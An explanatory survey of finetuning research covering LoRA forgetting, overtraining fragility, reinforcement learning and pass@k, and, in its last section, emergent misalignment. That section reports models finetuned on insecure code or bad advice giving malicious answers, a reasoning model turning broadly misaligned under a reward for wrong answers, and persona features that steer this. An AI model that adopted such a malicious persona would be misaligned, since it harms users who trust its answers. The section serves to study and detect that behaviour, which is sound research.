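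Shuttleworth and colleagues also finetuned RoBERTa-base to equal accuracy on six classification tasks. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. LoRA usually forgot less than full finetuning, but at high learning rates it forgot more. Across these runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. Adapters with α = 8 reached the same task scores as those with α = 2r, but had more intruders and forgot more.

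To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting its strength to 30% reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained piece of similar strength increased forgetting. Intruders at full strength therefore seem to cause much of the forgetting while adding little to test accuracy.

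In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate a threshold for each matrix from the strengths of its pretrained pieces, and predict an intruder when the adapter's strongest piece exceeds it. In Qwen2.5-7B, full finetuning spread its update over about 385 directions, and its strongest new piece reached only 0.5% of the typical threshold. LoRA has to put its whole update into a few directions, so it crosses the threshold much more easily.

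The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices, but using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices did equally well (83%). Unlike the median, the formula needs no trained adapter, and it also separated matrices with and without intruders well. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) found a related transition in a simplified model of attention, where forgetting sets in once the update exceeds a certain size.

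Xie and Alanwar then strengthened only the matrices above their thresholds, or only those below, by the same total amount. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on ordinary text. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. But 221 of the model's 224 matrices were above the threshold, so the second case concentrated the same total change in only three matrices. The comparison in Qwen was more balanced, with 143 matrices against 53, and perplexity rose by 4.2 and 2.7. An update's position matters as well as its size, but the Mistral result probably exaggerates how much.

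Studies that train a model on several tasks in a row disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full finetuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task, intruders accumulated and LoRA forgot more. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, with average forgetting of 0.6% for LoRA and 19.9% for full finetuning. But the LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they had probably learned less and had less to forget.

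### The effects of parameters, distance and data

The number of trained parameters mainly determines how much data a model can absorb before its learning slows down. On a clinical note-writing task, Baseten (2025) found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full finetuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. With less data, all the ranks did about equally well.

Forgetting depends on how far the model moves and in which directions. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, finetuned four models with about 1 billion weights at different learning rates and compared them at equal loss on the finetuning data. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal signals had rotated further from those of the base model. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles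 the reduction in loss, so larger steps rotate the signals more for the same improvement.

Xie and Alanwar saw a similar effect when they halved the learning rate of a rank-256 adapter for Mistral 7B. The increase in perplexity on ordinary text fell from 4.71 to 1.12, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The same change made little difference for Qwen, which had hardly forgotten anything at the higher rate. A direct penalty on movement also reduced forgetting, by about 4 points in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), but stronger penalties made the model learn less or learn more slowly.

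Moving the weights further from their pretrained values doesn't always help a model learn the new task. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that in full finetuning on mathematics and code, the Muon optimiser moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their pretrained direction as Adam did. The Muon models performed worse on the new task and forgot more.

Rank is a poor predictor of how far finetuning moves a model from its pretrained starting point. In the same experiments, lower ranks caused more forgetting when the learning rate was fixed, whereas Biderman and colleagues, who searched for the best learning rate, found that lower ranks caused less. *Least but not Last* (2026) provides further evidence against a general rule. On one dataset, LoRA and full finetuning reached almost equal accuracy and LoRA caused slightly more forgetting, while on another it caused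 much less.

More data usually increases both learning and forgetting, because training takes more steps. Forgetting also depends on the kind of data. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, the mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting, probably because they contain many ordinary English sentences. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of new examples, the loss on unseen examples fell in every experiment. But after about two passes through the same examples, that loss rose and the models became worse at following general instructions, without improving at the target task.

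### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The starting point also affects how much a model forgets, and more pretraining doesn't always help. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after finetuning on a dataset of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on some tests of general ability. They chose the best learning rate for each version, so a single badly chosen rate doesn't explain the result. The effect, which they call catastrophic overtraining, didn't appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

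They also added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise increased its perplexity. In this simple test, longer pretraining made the base model both better and more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighed the improvement.

A two-layer linear network shows how longer pretraining can increase the error on the pretraining data after finetuning. Suppose the best strength for a feature is p on the pretraining data and f on the finetuning data. If pretraining stops before the network has learned the feature, both layers' weights for it are near zero. A short finetuning run is then not enough for gradient descent to start learning it, so the error on the pretraining data is p². If the network learned the feature in pretraining, finetuning moves its strength to f, and the error becomes (f − p)². Longer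 pretraining therefore increases the error whenever f is more than twice p. With p = 1, it raises the error from 1 to 4 if f = 3, but lowers it from 1 to 0.25 if f = 1.5.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate late in pretraining causes much of the fragility. Gradient descent is stable only if its learning rate η is below 2/h, where h is the sharpness, meaning the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. A smaller learning rate therefore lets training settle in sharper regions, where a later finetuning step does more damage. During SmolLM3's pretraining, the learning rate stayed constant for a long time, and forgetting after finetuning rose suddenly when the rate began to fall.

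This timing is good evidence that the learning rate matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the number of tokens. In Springer and colleagues' experiments on small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every pretraining run, yet the longer runs still produced more fragile models. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations may be partly right. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling learning rate to sharpness is correlational.

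*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when finetuned on GSM8K. But in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), long pretraining did less damage when training moved gradually from the pretraining data to the instruction data, or kept mixing in some pretraining examples. The models still did well on the instruction task, so switching data abruptly had caused some of the forgetting.

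## Whether longer reinforcement learning reaches answers the base model could not

Researchers disagree about whether longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it give the best answers it already could more often. The dispute arises because reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has produced it.

### What a reward can raise

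Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y to a prompt, and A(y) the credit that the answer earns. Averaged over many attempts, each answer pushes the weights by

π(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y)

An answer that the model never writes has π(y) = 0, so it adds nothing to the push, however good it would have been.

The limit becomes an exact formula when training also charges for distance from the base model's outputs π₀:

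maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward, β is the price of distance, and KL(π‖π₀) is the sum over all answers of π · log(π/π₀). This KL divergence averages over the finetuned model's answers, whereas the one defined earlier averages over the pretrained model's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

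π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rewritten in terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

The formula has the same form as Bayesian updating. The base model's probabilities are the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Suppose a correct answer has a prior probability of 10% and a reward of 1, while the other answers share the remaining 90% and each have a reward of 0. The correct answer's probability rises to 45% at β = 0.5 and to 99.96% at β = 0.1. If its prior probability is 0, it stays at 0 for every β.

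The reward therefore acts as nearly certain evidence when β is low and produces only a modest update when β is high (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023). With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same distance from the base model. In a LessWrong post, Jozdien (2022) applied a similar idea to supervised finetuning, suggesting that polite, uncontroversial training texts act as evidence about the world the model is describing, which shifts and narrows its predictions.

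The formula leaves out whether training can find the optimum, which matters for the dispute. A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer has a prior of exactly 0, but training may almost never sample an answer whose prior is very small. At β = 0.05 the formula raises a prior of one in a million to 99.8%, yet a run that makes eight attempts per prompt would need about 125,000 visits to that prompt to sample the answer once.

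The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on answers to one problem can therefore raise the probability of a correct answer to another that the model has never solved.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Many different models can earn full reward on a task. Suppose a base model answers wrongly 60% of the time, gives the correct answer B 30% of the time and another correct answer C 10% of the time. If we discard the wrong answers, B rises to 75% and C to 25%, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the base model. Training on a supervised dataset that always uses C can also produce perfect accuracy, but at a divergence of 2.30.

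*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the filtered distribution is the closest one to the base model that earns full reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest such model even without a penalty for moving away from the base model. Gradient descent in a linear model similarly ends at the solution nearest its starting point, but with distance measured in weights instead of outputs. The convergence proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a convex set of possible models, meaning that any mixture of two models in the set is also in it. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the convexity condition.

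Shenfeld and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning. They tried dozens of settings for each method, with no KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's scores on six other benchmarks. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised finetuning came with large losses on the other benchmarks.

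To find out why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised finetuning, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different models could score perfectly. When they plotted forgetting of an earlier task against the KL divergence from the base model on the new task, both training methods followed the same curve. That divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. In the language models it accounted for 71%. They also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the base model and used it for supervised finetuning, and the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

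The source of the training text seems to matter most. On the chemistry task, supervised training on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A preference method that learned from good and bad answers the model hadn't written behaved like ordinary supervised finetuning, so penalising mistakes doesn't explain the difference between GRPO and supervised finetuning. This makes it more plausible that some of reinforcement learning's advantage in the 13-number experiment came from training on the model's own text. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in much larger models.

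### How few weights change

Reinforcement learning also leaves most stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found that 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights matched its base model's after more than 8,000 steps. After supervised finetuning of other models, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. Although reinforcement learning changed few weights, the update matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. After a full run had identified which weights changed, the group repeated it and trained only those weights. The model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 69.8% when all weights were trained.

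Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each training step, but that about 99% don't change in the 16-bit copy that the model computes with. This contradicts the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that most of the unchanged weights never received a gradient. The 16-bit values stay the same because of rounding. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit format, every weight changed and performance was identical.

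In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think that reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights and that rounding only exaggerates this tendency. In five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58% in one layer, compared with 43% expected by chance. But rounding alone could produce some of that overlap, because small weights need a smaller update to change after rounding in every run.

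Longer training may change more weights. Two long runs from that starting model left 38% and 36% of the weights unchanged, while three other runs left 46% to 54% unchanged. But we can't tell from these percentages whether the model gained an ability, since changing 13 numbers can also alter how a model answers.

### Pass@k and the crossing curves

To test for new abilities, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it follows the formula for random guessing, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually make n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

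pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers in 256 attempts, for example, pass@64 is 44%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 51%.

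Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse with many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, and the base models overtook the trained ones with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

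The starting models could also solve almost all of the problems that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

A model given more attempts is more likely to guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a version of AIME without the easily guessed problems, they found valid reasoning from the base model for five of the six hard problems they could judge.

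Their standard may have been lenient. One base-model solution that they print as correct uses the right method but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four numbers, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, because its wording was predictable under the base model. They tested this on only two problems. Predictable wording is also weak evidence that the base model would produce a particular solution. If a text of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.1, which is very low, the chance of sampling exactly that text is about 4 in 10⁴². The relevant quantity is the total probability of all correct solutions, which pass@k measures directly.

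The KL-penalised optimum raises the chance of success on every problem where correct answers earn more than wrong ones, so it can't explain why the trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's at large k. One possible cause is that training favours a method that works on most problems and, because all problems share the same weights, suppresses other methods that a few problems need. Lower diversity explains only part of the gap, because the base model stayed ahead when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's samples as varied as the base model's.

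### What longer runs have shown

Yue and colleagues followed one run with the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 mathematics problems. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
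| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With 128 prompts per step, 450 steps go through the same problems about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, a typical sign of overfitting. The fall in pass@256 may therefore be due more to repeating a small dataset than to long reinforcement learning in general.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this interpretation. It tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so average pass@256 did not show the gains. When the model was updated only on problems it had initially failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

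Some of the gains are probably luck. A problem that the model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed. A fair count would require retesting the base model on the same problems.

Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Zhu and colleagues, the *ProRL* model was trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, compared with 450 steps on mathematics in Yue and colleagues' study. But the training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that such distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, clearly raises pass@k at every k they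 tested. The *ProRL* results may therefore not apply to a base model.

Evidence from late 2026 is still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a run that seemed to have stopped improving and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the checker ignored formatting, so the gain was not just better formatting. The study separately tested 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so correct answers were not rare even then.

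In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the base model could not. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be only one problem.

### Harder problems and combined skills

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own model, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from one of several ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step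 was right, which largely ruled out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, because the base model was already close to the maximum at 128 attempts. When Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on those problems. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which the base model had solved even with 128 attempts. Across the experiments, pass@128 rose by up to 42%. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the clearest evidence here that training a model on answers it can sample may help it reach answers it practically couldn't sample before.

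The model did need some relevant pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that context. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a limit on what reinforcement learning adds. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One group of models learned to work forwards through the operations, another learned to work backwards, and a third saw both methods, assigned to problems at random.

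Models that knew only the forward method, only the backward method, or both all began reinforcement learning with about 80% accuracy on short problems. On longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, and none of them discovered the method they lacked. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suits which problem.

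Skills that a model learns separately don't reliably combine. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined problems improves performance on both those problems and the separate skills, while training only on the separate skills may not be enough for combined problems.

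*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning without linked problems. Both scores are average accuracy over eight attempts, so they show that the model became more reliable on longer chains, but not that it was unable to solve such chains before.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown, the number game from the random-guessing experiments. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with new structures. They mastered expressions that split into two equal-sized parts, such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), before deeply nested ones.

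Reinforcement learning may do more to extend what a model can solve when the model uses tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first search for the director's name and then for the nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions for 1,000 steps. They then tested it on 100 questions that needed searches in sequence, with 64 attempts at each. The trained model solved 81 and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. Supervised finetuning on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions lowered the total to 73.

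A split of five to one or more uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Questions needing two independent searches also split five to one. Together that makes ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three, so a few changes in each direction are normal.

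### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about whether solving more problems with existing methods counts as something new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't create new behaviour, because their models used only methods they had seen. But the random assignment of methods hadn't taught the models which one to use, and learning this took them to over 95%. Zhai and colleagues similarly find that reinforcement learning mainly favours existing strategies that make better use of the search results, but they call the outcome an expansion because the model solves more questions.

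If a model's abilities are defined by the problems it solves, they depend on how many attempts it gets. Zhai and colleagues define them as the problems the model would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Since a model gives every token some probability, that definition would include almost any problem with a written answer, unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts even random tokens would form a correct solution, but they consider 128 to 1,024 attempts realistic.

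Whether that test is fair depends on how the model is used. If a program can check the answers, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can be useful, and training that removes this rare success does harm. A person who asks once and can't check the reply wouldn't benefit from 999 more attempts. For that person, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% is as good as a new ability.

Longer training might make rare successes common by first rewarding the model on easier problems. Suppose a problem needs five operations and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per update, that is about one success every 100 updates, too few to learn much from. On problems with two operations, the model would succeed about ten times per update. If training on those raises the reliability of each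 operation to 90%, the model will solve the five-operation problem 59% of the time, even if it has never been rewarded for solving one.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which training worked best on problems just beyond what the model could already do. Both sides can be right about their own experiments, because training on a fixed set of problems mostly strengthens answers the model already gives, while training on gradually harder problems can make each gain the starting point for the next. The calculation assumes that easy and hard problems use the same operations. Training on gradually harder problems wouldn't help a model find a method if it had none of the parts, like the forward-only models that never learned to work backwards.

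In such cases, the first success may have to come from outside the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, since each model also received worked solutions, though only about 60.

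## Narrow training data that change behaviour broadly

Finetuning can change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with its training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to everyday questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

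Betley and colleagues used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives two examples of such flaws: code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and code that gives too many users access to a file. Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the answers. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), careful filtering removed comments and variable names that referred to security, so the text never mentioned the flaws.

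The test questions had nothing to do with code; one asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt report misaligned answer rates of about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When they repeated the Qwen experiment, they found a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

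Two control datasets help identify the cause. In one, the assistant answered the requests with secure code. In the other, its answers had the same kind of flaws as the original data, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate educational reason. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither dataset produced the effect, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause it. The models seem to have learned from whether the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user, as in the original data, or doing what the user wanted, as in the educational version.

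The contrast between secure and insecure code is less clear in a smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time before this training, 1.34% after training on secure code and 4.01% after training on insecure code. Training it on subtly harmful legal advice instead raised the rate to 25.29%.

### Why a small search can cause a broad change

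For the Qwen model, Betley and colleagues trained only a rank-32 adapter. Turner and colleagues later went down to a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trained numbers. A rank limit restricts how many directions the update has, but not which inputs it acts on. If the one direction a rank-1 adapter adds affects how the model answers in general, the change can appear on any topic.

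Restricting finetuning to a lower-rank adapter can make the change in behaviour broader. Drake and Eberstadt finetuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at several adapter ranks. At rank 1, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% with full finetuning. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious way of responding that the model already has and that makes insecure code somewhat more likely.

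To test this, they estimated a misalignment direction from the difference between the model's internal signals on misaligned and aligned answers. Before finetuning, moving the signals along this direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope near zero. After full finetuning the slope was only −0.004, which is consistent with the model having found another solution. But the slope can't be the whole explanation, because the initial slope for secure code was −0.37, not much flatter, and secure code caused hardly any misalignment.

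Unequal learning rates also weaken the comparison between methods. In the main runs, the adapter's learning rate was half that of full finetuning, although LoRA usually works best at a rate at least ten times higher than full finetuning's, so the adapter had probably learned less. But less training alone doesn't explain the result, because versions of the model saved throughout full finetuning never gave more than 0.75% misaligned answers.

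The pattern doesn't hold in general. The 7- and 14-billion-weight models showed no peak at low rank. Full finetuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned, and full finetuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. Misalignment can therefore spread more or less under a restricted search than under an unrestricted one, depending on the model and the data.

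### Shared internal features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change behind the effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which split the signals in the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after finetuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model's signals to see whether it caused misalignment, and identified the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly.

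The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona makes flawed code or bad advice more likely, so it lowers the loss on all the finetuning examples at once. It also makes the model malicious on other topics, because the persona affects those too. In terms of the two-weight model, the persona is a strong pretrained feature that reduces the error while the weights change little.

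A reinforcement learning experiment supports this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned even though it was trained only on a numerical reward, with no examples of malice. Some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

The change is also easy to reverse. Finetuning on about 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the size of the original dataset, removed nearly all the misaligned answers. In datasets that mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, so measuring it could give an earlier warning than testing the model's answers.

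Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Of 126 features they selected as plausible causes, 25 produced misalignment when added. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after finetuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect. How much a feature had changed during finetuning didn't predict its effect, so the causal tests were necessary.

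They also searched a million web pages for text that activates these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Finetuning directly on these pages mostly made the models incoherent. A language model then turned the same material into questions and answers. After finetuning on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages, so both the content and the question-and-answer format contribute. One interpretation is that finetuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

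A competing explanation is that narrow finetuning undoes earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found this explanation insufficient. Their finetuned versions of the instruction-following model all drifted back towards the base model to a similar degree, regardless of the finetuning method or whether the training code was secure, but only the adapters trained on insecure code moved along the misalignment direction. The loss of previously learned good behaviour may still contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during finetuning, and that reactivating them can make the model behave well again.

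Narrow finetuning can also change behaviour broadly when the data contain nothing harmful, so checking the data for harmful examples does not rule it out. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned a model to use archaic names for birds. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, summarises the result: the model could then take on a 19th-century persona and change its answers to questions unrelated to birds. Old bird names are more likely in text from that century, so imitating the period is one way to fit the data.

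### When spillover is unavoidable

Awasthi and colleagues treat all these cases as finetuning spillover, meaning unintended changes in the model's behaviour on inputs outside the finetuning data. They prove a lower bound on its size using the first-order approximation, which gives each input its own gradient list. The finetuning tangent space consists of all the directions made by adding multiples of the training examples' gradient lists. While the approximation holds, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely within this space.

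The size of the spillover depends on how strongly movement in that space affects other inputs. Suppose the weights take a step of length 1 in some direction v within the tangent space. Let J(x) be the gradient list for an input x, with one row per output if the model has several. Averaged over the inputs where we want to measure spillover, the squared change in the outputs is vᵀKv, where

K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

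The tangent-space overlap γ comes from the direction with the smallest effect:

γ² = min vᵀKv / ‖v‖², over all directions v in the tangent space

If γ is above zero, no movement within the tangent space leaves the other outputs untouched. Define the spillover as half the average squared change in those outputs. The theorem then states that

spillover ≥ c · (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here r₀ is the list of errors on the training examples before finetuning, σ is the largest change in the training outputs that a step of length 1 can produce, and c is a positive constant. (The full version has an extra factor for the scale of the outputs.)

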